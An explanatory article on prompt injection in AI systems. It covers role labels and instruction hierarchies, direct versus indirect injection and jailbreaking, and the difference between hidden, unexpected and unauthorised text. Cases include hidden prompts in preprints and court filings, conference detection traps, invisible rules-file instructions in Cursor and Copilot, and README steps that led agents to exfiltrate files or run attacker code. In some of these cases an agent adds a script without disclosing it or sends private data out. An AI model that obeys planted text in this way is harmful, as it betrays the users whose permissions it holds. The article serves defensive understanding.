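# Prompts hidden in unexpected inputs: a recurring pattern in AI security incidents

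## How text becomes an instruction to a language model

Prompt injection is a weakness of software built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It occurs when an AI system treats text as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to direct the system. The text may be in a web page that a user wants summarised, an email, the title of a bug report or a file in a code repository. Public cases from 2025 and 2026 involve all of these routes. Tracing the text from its author to the model shows that these cases are related.

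### What the model receives

A language model takes a sequence of text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Beyond what it learned in training, the model can use only the information in that sequence, which engineers call the context. The context includes all the text the model receives at one moment, from every source.

The application around the model assembles the context from the developer's standing instructions on what the product does and how it should answer, the user's request, and the earlier turns of the conversation. If the task calls for outside material, the application also fetches and adds a document, a search result or a web page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source: OpenAI itself,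 the developer, the user, the model's own earlier output, or a tool, which is a program the model can call on. The application sets the role outside the model, so the model cannot alter it. The model then receives the messages as one stream of tokens.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The gardener who wrote the page has added a sentence asking any AI system that reads it to mention her beehives in summaries. The application fetches the page, so the model's context now holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the full text of the page, including the gardener's sentence. The page is labelled as tool output. The model may summarise the advice on soil, watering and pruning and leave out the beehives, or it may report that the page contains a note to AI systems. Either would serve the user. But the summary may also end with a line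 about the beehives. In that case the gardener's sentence has worked as an instruction, and the user, who never asked about beehives, can't easily tell why the summary mentions them. The gardener didn't need to break into any system, because she wrote on her own page and the application fetched it at the user's request.

### Labels that guide without binding

Developers intend the label to determine whether the model treats text as an instruction. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions by source, with the company's fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developers and users. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default. The model should use them as information and ignore any instructions in them, unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to that text. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and announced the change in *An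 updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version still has a chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

The exception for delegated authority is needed because users sometimes want an assistant to act on what a text says. If the user had asked the assistant to enter the page's planting schedule in a calendar, the page's "sow in March" should shape what the assistant does. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) formally states that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. In its example, the same email is plain information in one conversation and amounts to a directive to share project details in another. A filter that deleted every imperative sentence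 from incoming text would therefore not solve the problem, since it would also delete recipes, manuals and to-do lists.

Language models follow the ranking mostly because of training. For *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI trained a model to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output. The paper found that training made the model far more robust than just stating the ranking in the system message, and that in some cases combining the two worked best. With either method, the model only tends to follow the ranking. When an operating system denies a user access to a file, a separate piece of code has checked a permission, and it would return the same answer however the user phrased the request. A language model has no such check inside it. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that current architectures have no built-in mechanism for marking which parts of the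 input are instructions and which are data. It proposes adding one by rotating the numerical vectors that represent data tokens, so that they differ from those of instructions from the start. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that role labels and delimiters are useful engineering but "do not create a hard security boundary".

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels matter inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probe to text that reads like a user's request but is labelled as a tool's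 output. For three of the models, the probe gave "user" a probability of between 79 and 88 per cent despite the tool label. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

Even so, the labels are of some use. In a separate test of plain injected commands, Ye and colleagues found that all but one of the models complied in at most 2 per cent of cases, while the exception complied in 26 per cent. The researchers suspect that models score well mainly because they have learned to recognise familiar attacks, rather than because they reliably track where text came from. If they are right, a low failure rate on known attacks is a poor guide to how a model will handle an attack that uses new wording or arrives by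 a new route.

### From text to action

The worst outcome described so far is a misleading summary. An agent can do more harm because it is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, sending mail or clicking in a browser. The model still only produces text. The developer's part of the context lists the available tools and the format for calling them. When the model's output names a tool in that format, the application runs the tool, appends its response to the context as a new message and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the end of the turn.

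Text that enters this loop at an early step stays in the context, so a sentence on the first page the agent opened can affect what it does several steps later. The tools also run with the user's permissions. Mail goes out from the user's own account, commands run on the user's machine, and the receiving systems get a properly authorised request. If the gardener had asked AI readers to enter her open day in the user's diary, an assistant with calendar access could have done so, and the calendar would have accepted the entry. An unwanted calendar entry does little damage, but text like this can also trigger actions that nobody can reverse. OpenAI lists purchases, deleted files and web requests that carry private data among the side effects an assistant should keep to a minimum.

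Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His rule for estimating the damage is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools.

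### The name, and the comparison with SQL

The term prompt injection became common in September 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. His prompt asked for a translation, but the text to be translated contained a request to do something else. GPT-3 followed that request, even when the prompt warned at length that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He was struck that programmers were building products on GPT-3 by joining two strings, their own instructions followed by whatever the user had typed. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva with an earlier use of the phrase, "a prompt-injection attack", on 13 May 2022.

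Within days, people got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to reveal its instructions and post a mock threat against the president. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work.

Both early uses of the name draw on SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting the visitor's input, such as a username, into a prewritten line of SQL. A visitor who types SQL punctuation instead of a name can end the username field early, and the database will run whatever follows as a command. Goodside's translation prompt is similar, since in both cases a programmer combined trusted and untrusted text and the machine acted on the result.

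SQL injection and prompt injection need different defences, however. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command with a placeholder in it and passing the username separately. The database treats the username purely as a value, so nothing in it can become part of the command. This works because SQL has a fixed grammar that separates commands from the values they use. English grammar makes no such separation. For example, a gardener would read "Water in the morning" as an instruction, while someone summarising the page would report it as a fact, and no punctuation mark distinguishes the two uses.

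Willison at first hoped for something like parameterised prompts, with instructions in one slot and data in another. A reader told him that one of OpenAI's models already had separate instruction and input fields but was still vulnerable to injection through the input. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post calling the parameterised solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C attributes this to the model having no separate categories for data and instructions, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Whether anyone can build a boundary between the two is a separate question.

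### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's examples and the Twitter bot are cases of direct prompt injection, in which the application's user supplies the hostile text. If anyone is harmed, it is usually the developer, whose product now does something it was not built for.

Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that a system reads while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and gave the first systematic account in *Not what you've signed up for*, posted in February 2023, when search engines and office software were just acquiring chatbots. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person at the keyboard. They showed that an attacker who never touches the victim's system can leave text where the system is likely to retrieve it. They sorted the routes by how the text travels. An attacker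 can put it in a public source such as a website or a code repository, email it to the target, or rely on users to paste in something they copied elsewhere. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built for the purpose. In the Bing attack, text on a page open in the browser could affect the chatbot even though the person viewing the page could not see it.

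The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not establish how often it would work. The list of possible harms was long for early 2023, ranging from data theft and fraud to messages that an email assistant would read, follow and forward to other assistants. Some of these harms were forecasts, since few assistants could send anything at the time. The main change since then is that models can use more tools.

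In the indirect form, the user did ask the system to read the text, so the central idea is authority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, define the attack as embedded instructions influencing an agent beyond the authority granted to the content that contains them. They add that permission to publish something is not authority to direct the agent that reads it. The gardener may write what she likes on her page, and the user may let it inform the summary, but neither gives her authority over the assistant.

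Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. A jailbreaker is a user who attacks the limits set on their own session, typically to get a model to produce material that its maker has trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) objected to calling this prompt injection. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. The distinction matters to people using an assistant because a jailbreaker intends the attack, whereas the victim of an indirect injection has made an ordinary request and may notice nothing.

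There is a case for treating jailbreaks and prompt injections together. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both as lower-ranking text overriding higher-ranking text, with the user overriding the system's rules in a jailbreak and a tool's output overriding the user in an injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues of security threats, from OWASP and MITRE, also file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The firm sells products in this area, but its complaint is fair, because "prompt injection" may refer to any of these attacks when a vendor promises protection from it or a survey counts it.

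## Hidden, unexpected and unauthorised: three different properties

Only lack of authority makes a piece of text an injection, although concealment and surprise often accompany it. News stories about prompt injection tend to stress concealment, but the gardener's sentence about the beehives was in ordinary type on her own page, where the user could have read it by scrolling down, and it could still change the summary. Many assistants also keep the developer's standing instructions out of the user's sight, and nobody calls those an attack. Reports mix in surprise as well, because nobody had thought of a CV or an image caption as a possible source of instructions for an AI system.

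### What the three words mean

Text is hidden when the model receives it but a person looking at the usual view of the same content does not see it. The software may never display the text, as with the notes that programmers leave in a web page's code, or may display it invisibly, such as in white letters on a white background. The text may also be in normal type where nobody reads, such as line 4,000 of a log file. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts injection attacks along nine dimensions, one of which is whether a given view shows the text. By that definition the log line is visible, even if nobody looks at it. But people can miss an attack in an unread line just as they can miss one in white letters.

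Text is unexpected when it arrives by a channel that the system's developers or users never thought of as a source of instructions. This depends on what people know, so the same text can stop being unexpected over time. White-on-white text was a trick for climbing search rankings 25 years ago, as Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, but few people expected that a machine would one day treat such text as instructions. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, traces the idea to early 2023, when the computer scientist Mark Riedl convinced Bing's chatbot that he was an expert on time travel. Riedl had put white text on his personal web page, according to Murray (2025) in *PhantomLint*, and later that year the press reported job applicants doing the same in their CVs. CVs are therefore hardly an unexpected channel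 for a recruiter who runs them through a language model today.

Text is unauthorised when its author has no right to direct what the system does. Whether the author has that right depends on what the user asked for as well as on who wrote the text, as with the gardener's planting schedule. Chang and colleagues point out that an instruction can be unauthorised even when it comes from a trusted source. A company's system may treat all internal email as trusted, but a colleague can still send an instruction that neither the user nor the company's policy allows.

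An instruction is an injection if it is unauthorised, whether or not it is also hidden or unexpected. Suppose an assistant obeys a stranger's instruction hidden in white type. This would still be an injection if the type were black, or if every user had been warned that the assistant reads such text. It would not be an injection, even in white type, if the user had asked the assistant to do whatever the text's author wanted. Concealment and surprise matter because they keep people from intervening. A person who checks the content can miss hidden text, and people don't think to check an unexpected channel.

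Once software has reduced a page to text, the model can't see the colour or size of the words. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

### How the layout gets lost

Text can be hidden because a document's appearance and its machine-readable text are separate. A web page is a file that contains words and rules for displaying them, and a browser applies the rules to draw the page. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web developers, describes one command that returns the contents of every element and another that takes the styling into account and leaves out hidden elements. The second command takes more computation because the browser has to work out the layout first.

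Simple text extractors read a page's code and keep the words without applying the display rules, so they also keep text that no visitor can see. Saxton (2026) reports in *Hidden prompts in web content* that hidden text got through every extractor he tried. PDFs have a similar separation between displayed and extractable text. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a PDF as instructions for drawing characters and shapes, together with text that software can extract without drawing anything. People want extractable text because they can search it, copy it or have a screen reader read it aloud, and someone looking up a single fact doesn't need the formatting.

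The font colour, however, would have revealed the concealment. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a Connecticut judge discovered hidden instructions in a court filing because he noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper. In the extracted text, the gap would have closed up and the hidden sentences would have followed the visible ones like any others.

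For this reason, analysing the extracted text cannot establish that part of it was hidden. Murray's own paper, for example, quotes many injected instructions, all in visible type, so a scanner that checked only wording would flag it. His tool instead renders the suspicious part of the document as an image, reads the image with character recognition, and compares the result with the extracted text. Any extracted text missing from the image is hidden. On a corpus of 3,402 documents, the false-alarm rate was about 0.09 per cent. The recognition software can read fainter text than people can, so Murray blurs faint areas first to bring its reading closer to a person's.

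This kind of comparison detects only concealment, so it would not flag the gardener's beehives but would flag hidden text that someone was authorised to put there.

### A council page and an algebra quiz

On 15 September 2026 Saxton, who runs a system of several AI agents at home, briefly published a fake council page about a bin collection subscription priced at £52 a year. He planted six instructions for AI readers in it. One was to say that the subscription was free, and the others were to take actions such as running a command, starting another agent or sending his configuration files to an outsider. Two never reached a model because they were in a code comment and an image description, which the extractor did not count as text. The other four all reached the model in the same form, as ordinary page text. Saxton calls all six hidden, but one of these four was a note to AI assistants that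 visitors to the page could see.

Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, from a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. When he checked afterwards, he found no new file, task, email or agent. The page delivered four unauthorised instructions but caused no injection, because an injection also requires the system to treat the text as an instruction. Saxton was pleased with the result but does not rely on it, because the next page will be worded differently. A test of one page on one person's system also cannot establish a failure rate.

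Howard's experiment, published in November 2026, had less clear results. He prepared two versions of an Algebra II quiz that looked the same in print, each with five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's text layer also included a sixth problem (an ordinary quadratic equation) and several requests aimed at AI solvers, such as one to identify their provider and version. He gave each version to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, using a fresh session each time, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

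Both assistants solved the problems on the page when given the clean version. With the doctored version, they also correctly solved the sixth problem. Neither visibly complied with the requests aimed at AI solvers. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it was included for completeness. Before giving the solution, Codex also wrote that the problem was not part of the visible quiz and that notes directed at AI counted as content, not instructions.

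It is hard to decide whether this was an injection, because a user who asks for answers to a quiz wants the assistant to follow the instructions in it. A line asking the reader to solve an equation would normally have the user's authority. Howard argues that his request covered only the quiz, not every string that software could extract from the file. That is the better reading, since anyone making the same request with the printed page in hand would have meant the problems on it.

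Concealment therefore has some bearing on authority. People give a document authority based on what they can see in it, so that authority is less likely to cover hidden text. But concealment is only evidence about what the user wanted, and a user may want hidden text followed. A teacher who suspected that a problem had dropped out in printing would have been glad of the sixth answer. In any case, the only harm was one extra algebra answer, which was openly labelled. Howard ran each assistant once on each version, which shows that hidden text can enlarge a task but not how often it does.

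### Papers that address their reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding 17 preprints, papers posted before peer review, that contained concealed instructions to AI systems, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, ran his own searches and found 18, all on the server arXiv and none on four others. Most used a sentence or two to ask for a favourable verdict, but three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention. Lin calls his count a lower bound because authors could include the text during review and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

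Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* quotes one co-author, a professor at Waseda University, defending the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this view the text could affect only people who were breaking the rules. Lin answers that a genuine trap would ask for something neutral or absurd, whereas these instructions consistently favoured the paper's authors. A more direct objection is that authors decide what their paper argues but have no authority over how a reviewer, or the reviewer's software, judges it. A reviewer who breaks the rules by consulting a chatbot does not give them that authority. The same applies to the many CVs that Murray found, almost all with hidden text recommending that the employer hire the applicant.

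The text in the papers may have had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried wording from real preprints in a simple test and could not show that it made any difference, because the model reviewed the paper favourably without it. Lin, however, cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Neither result affects whether the instructions were authorised, since that doesn't depend on whether they worked.

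In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used the technique to detect reviewers' use of AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that they added to every submitted paper an instruction that a person would not normally see. It told any AI model to include in its review two phrases picked at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They flagged 795 of those reviewers' reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews, and a person checked each one. The conference then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers who had broken that agreement.

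The organisers' text fits the definition of prompt injection, even though they had a rule to enforce and took care to avoid false accusations. They had authority over the reviewers, who had accepted the conference's terms, but a reviewer's chatbot acts on the reviewer's behalf. Because every paper carried an instruction, some could also reach the chatbots of reviewers who were allowed to use AI. A fair defence of the organisers is that anyone who accepts a ban accepts its enforcement, and that the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Teachers who plant odd words in essay questions to catch AI-written homework could offer a similar defence. Such defences show that someone may have good reasons to inject a prompt, but the mechanism is the same.

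Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, did the same later in 2026. One of its reviewers, Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word files, which makes some hidden text visible. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), he at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. Auer could not tell from the hidden text alone who had put it there, which he needed to know to judge it.

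### Hidden text before a court

On 24 July 2026, in the Connecticut case *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion with tiny white text telling any AI model to agree with it and to work towards undoing a clerk's earlier ruling, according to the decision quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). The court does not use AI to review filings, so no system there followed these instructions. On 6 August, Judge Walter Spader Jr. punished the attempt by barring the plaintiff from filing electronically, and the case continues on paper. Bush and Gray believe this is the first time a US court has punished such an attack on itself. A Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers for white text in a petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). That court's own AI flagged the text, according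 to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Spader gives concealment more weight than the argument above does. In passages reproduced by Berman (2026) in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, he wrote that the plaintiff was free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain words that everyone could see and answer. He considered hiding the instruction to be itself "evidence of its malicious purpose", and compared it with an *ex parte* communication, in which one side speaks to the judge without the other side's knowledge. He gave no weight to whether the tactic was unexpected. Connecticut's new court rule on AI dealt with unreliable output, and its drafters had hardly imagined a litigant tampering with the input, but Spader held that the old duties of good faith and candour still applied.

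The plaintiff told the court, and later 404 Media (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*), that the text was an audit to find out whether the court used AI. Lin's objection to the professor's defence applies here too, because such an audit does not need to ask for a ruling in the auditor's favour. 404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT denied the motion and, when asked about injected text, said it had noticed and ignored it.

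After Spader's warning, the plaintiff hid more text in new filings: a greeting, some jokes and a link to a cartoon clip. This text was as invisible as the first batch, but it contained no instructions for a machine, and Spader accepted that it was not an attempt at injection. He still held it against the plaintiff. A court depends on every party reading the same document, and hidden text of any kind breaks that condition. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had raised this worry a year earlier in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, asking whether court systems sometimes "ingest one document while the judge reads another".

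So the court's concern overlaps with the security engineer's but differs from it. If the plaintiff had printed the instruction in black, it would have deceived nobody, and on Spader's account there might have been nothing to punish. But a summarising tool that followed it would still have served one party's interests.

### Open requests, and descriptions for blind users

Some publishers address AI readers directly. While assessing sources for his own search system, Saxton found one such message in a README, the introductory file of a software project, and another in a vendor's programming documentation. The second was an instruction for any AI reading the documentation to fetch an index file first. An assistant helping someone learn the vendor's software may well do best to fetch the index, because it would be serving the user and treating the note as information about where things are. If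 the note also contained an instruction to recommend the vendor's most expensive plan, an assistant that did so because of the note would be following an injection, even though the instruction was visible to anyone.

Instructions on a website can be unauthorised even when the site's owner put them there. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched half of a monthly snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and traced 80.6 per cent of the instructions they found there to site operators. Across their whole collection, about 70 per cent of instances were in parts of the page that browsers never display. Some operators wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. They may have good legal or moral grounds for that, and can press the claim against the companies whose crawlers copy their pages, but it gives them no general right to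 direct their visitors' AI assistants.

Most people don't see image descriptions, which site owners write so that screen readers can tell blind users what a picture shows. Chang and colleagues judge whether accessibility text is hidden by which view a person is using, rather than classing it as hidden in itself. The same description can be available to a blind user and hidden from a sighted colleague on the same page.

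Whether a model receives such text depends on the software. Saxton's extractor dropped his image description, but OpenAI's Atlas browser read ARIA tags, a related set of labels that tell screen readers what each part of a page is for. In its *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, OpenAI invited site owners to add these tags so that its agent would work better. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, objected to using labels meant for disabled people as guidance for bots. OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), but the episode shows that models can start receiving a kind of text long after people began writing it for other readers.

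An honest image description is not an injection, even if few people see it and its author didn't expect a model to read it. If the gardener describes a photograph as showing a beehive behind a row of tomato plants, she is only giving the model a fact. Adding a request that AI readers recommend her honey would make it an attempted injection, even if a blind user hears every word. A tool that stripped out all image descriptions to be safe would remove her request, but also any mention of what the pictures show.

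## Repository files: guidance that agents should follow and text they should only read

Unlike image descriptions, some text in a software project is meant for AI agents, so an agent that ignored every instruction it found in a file would be of little use there.

Developers keep such a project in a repository, a folder of code and documents with a history of every change, usually hosted on a site such as GitHub. A coding agent has tools to read and change those files and run commands. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor.

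### What an agent loads when a project opens

When a developer starts a session in a repository, the agent's software looks for instruction files and adds their text to the context. These files have fixed names, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, or a fixed location, like Cursor's rules files. Developers use them to tell the agent which conventions to follow, which commands to run and which folders never to touch. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites a count in which 90.6 per cent of the GitHub repositories that configured a coding agent had such a file.

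The agent reads the rest of the repository piece by piece, as the task requires. It may open the README, read code comments, consult the documentation of a dependency (an outside library that the project relies on), or run the tests and read their output. People wrote most of this text to inform other people, and an agent should normally treat it as information.

Suppose the gardener has put a small planting-calendar program on GitHub. In AGENTS.md, she asks agents to write dates with the day first and to run the tests before finishing. A friend who has offered to fix a bug wants his agent to do both. She has also left a comment in the code to delete the frost table after the spring release. The friend's agent should leave the table alone, because he asked for a bug fix and the comment is her reminder to herself. She wrote both instructions in the same repository, and they differ only in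 the purpose of the file that contains them.

"Never follow instructions in files" is a bad rule for coding agents. Following instruction files and only reading the rest also has a weakness, because the software recognises an instruction file by its name and location, and anyone can write a file with that name. When a developer downloads a stranger's project to evaluate it, the agent may load the stranger's instructions just as it would load the developer's own. In the terms of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a developer who works in a repository delegates some authority to its instruction file. Whether that is wise depends on who wrote the file and whether anyone on the project has read it.

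### Who reviews the guidance

On GitHub, people usually propose changes to a project through a pull request, which others can comment on before a maintainer accepts it. Automated tools do part of the checking for code by catching programs that don't compile or that fail their tests, but no comparable tool can establish whether a sentence of guidance is true, up to date or safe. Yang and colleagues conclude that review is the only check on instruction files, and they set out to learn how often that review happens.

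The researchers collected 2,870 pull requests that changed an instruction file, from 2,246 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). In 71.9 per cent of the pull requests, nobody substantively reviewed the instruction file. Of these, 721 had no effective review at all, and 949 had comments about other parts of the change. The rest had only bare approvals or comments that described the file without judging it.

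How these changes arrive partly explains why reviewers neglect them. In 69 per cent of cases, the pull request also changed other files, typically four and most often code. In 67 per cent, it added instructions without changing existing ones, so the reviewer usually had no earlier version to compare them with. The share of unreviewed changes across GitHub is probably higher than the study's figure, because the study included a pull request only if someone other than its author had left a review comment anywhere in it.

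AI reviewers would not currently close this gap. The researchers collected and checked 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised about instruction files, then had Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode review the same changes with access to the whole repository. The agents raised between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent of those concerns. About a quarter of the concerns that people raised were about missing or mistaken guidance, such as a rule to build the project with a version of a programming language that did not yet exist. The study included no planted attacks, so it did not measure how often a reviewer would miss a hostile instruction.

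Projects may not gain much from instruction files. Yang and colleagues cite research in which the files did not significantly improve agents' success on programming tasks and made the agents over 20 per cent more expensive to run. A team that finds its file too long to review could reasonably cut it.

### Hidden rules in Cursor and Copilot

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a test of a malicious rules file by researchers at Pillar Security. To a human reader, the file looked like harmless advice on writing web pages, but it also contained instructions in invisible characters. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, it included a script loaded from an outside site that an attacker could have controlled, and its reply did not mention the script. GitHub Copilot did the same, according to SC Media.

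The researchers demonstrated this on their own machines, with no outside victim. It matters because one bad file could keep working for a long time. Once a rules file is in a repository, it affects every later session of everyone on the team, and anyone who copies the project to build on it also copies the rules. Developers also share rules files in public collections, and Karliner's team found that the hidden characters did not show on the GitHub pages where maintainers approve contributions to those collections. Hidden text spreads easily even among people who know about it. Karliner's list of references includes a harmless line in invisible characters addressed to AI readers, probably copied along with the title of the article he was citing.

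Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this on 8 March, after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. Pillar reported it to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. But on 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website for files that contain this kind of hidden text.

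The developer in this scenario had agreed only to the advice on web pages. As with Howard's quiz, approval of a document reasonably covers only what a person could see in it. The companies still had a point, because developers add rules files for the assistant to follow, and the assistant did follow this one. A careful reader could also have found the added script in the finished page's code.

GitHub's warning addresses that part of the problem well because it alerts readers that the file contains more than the screen shows. It helps less if the developer never views the file on GitHub's site. It also doesn't flag a harmful rule written in visible text, and if most changes to these files get no real review, an attacker may not need to hide anything.

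### READMEs and the request to install

A README is an ordinary file, but it usually lists the steps for installing the software, and a developer who asks an agent to install a project wants the agent to follow them. The request therefore gives the README some authority, just as the user in an earlier example gave some to the gardener's planting schedule. An instruction to send the developer's private files to a stranger falls outside that request, even if it appears as step four of the installation.

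Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, measured how often an agent would carry out such a step. They took 500 real READMEs from GitHub, 100 for each of five programming languages, and added to each setup section a request that would pass on a private file if followed. One researcher inserted the request, and two others judged whether it looked plausible in that document. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with access to a terminal, the file system and the internet. For each condition they drew 200 of the files at random, and repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server that they ran.

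The success rate reached 85 per cent. Press accounts that give this as the rate at which "AI agents" leak data are wrong, because it is the highest figure across different versions of the attack and comes from a single agent. The programming language and the position of the text in the README made little difference to the rate. However, the agent refused far more often when asked to email the file than when the file would leave through what looked like routine system work, although the loss to the user would have been the same. This fits the suspicion of Ye and colleagues that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks.

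Kao and colleagues also tested four other models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a simulation. The models had a set of mock functions, some of which would have leaked data if they had been real, and they called one of the leaking functions in 46 to 79 per cent of cases. No files were actually sent, so these figures aren't comparable with the 85 per cent.

In a further comparison of four complete agent systems, all four attempted the injected step, but only Anthropic's completed it. One of the others, OpenDevin, issued the right command, but its closed environment blocked outgoing traffic. The paper calls this "a capability gap, not a security gap". That seems too harsh, because blocking outgoing traffic is a security measure, and it worked. The model was as easily misled as the others, but the user's file would not have been sent out.

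In the study's test of human readers, fifteen people from a European university, mostly with technical backgrounds, each read three of the doctored READMEs, and none of them identified the inserted text as suspicious. In about half of the 45 readings they noted nothing odd, and in most of the others they complained only about grammar or awkward phrasing. The researchers had asked them to suggest improvements to clarity and completeness, without mentioning security, to imitate the way developers usually read a README. The result is good evidence that casual readers won't notice such an instruction, but little can be inferred from it about whether a person looking for one would find it, which the paper lists as a question for later work.

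Some of the AI models did better when the researchers asked them directly whether a README was safe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 flagged nine out of ten files with the inserted text and none of the clean ones. They missed most of the attacks in a harder version of the test, so the researchers don't consider the problem solved. Still, when asked a one-line question about safety, the models could detect the kind of instruction that agents carried out when they came across it during a task.

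All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones resist many known attacks better, but they are still vulnerable. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex running models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to assess the code of an open-source library, which people do because they don't yet trust the library. Text planted in the library then led the agent to run the attacker's code.

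In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub for hidden text. They found hidden text addressed to AI systems in 107 repositories and judged it to be an attack in four. The number may be low partly because a project's maintainers control its README, so an attacker must either be a maintainer willing to harm the users whose agents read it or get a change past a maintainer. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed requests in ordinary type like those Kao and colleagues inserted.

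### A repository that passes inspection

On 25 June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, published *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, which demonstrates an attack using a repository with no obviously hostile text. They had Claude Code set up a project it had just downloaded. The agent read the setup notes, met a routine error and applied the project's recommended fix. The fix started a script that fetched a command from outside the repository and ran it. The developer saw two lines of reassuring output, but the command had given the attackers control of the machine with all of the developer's permissions, including access to stored passwords and keys.

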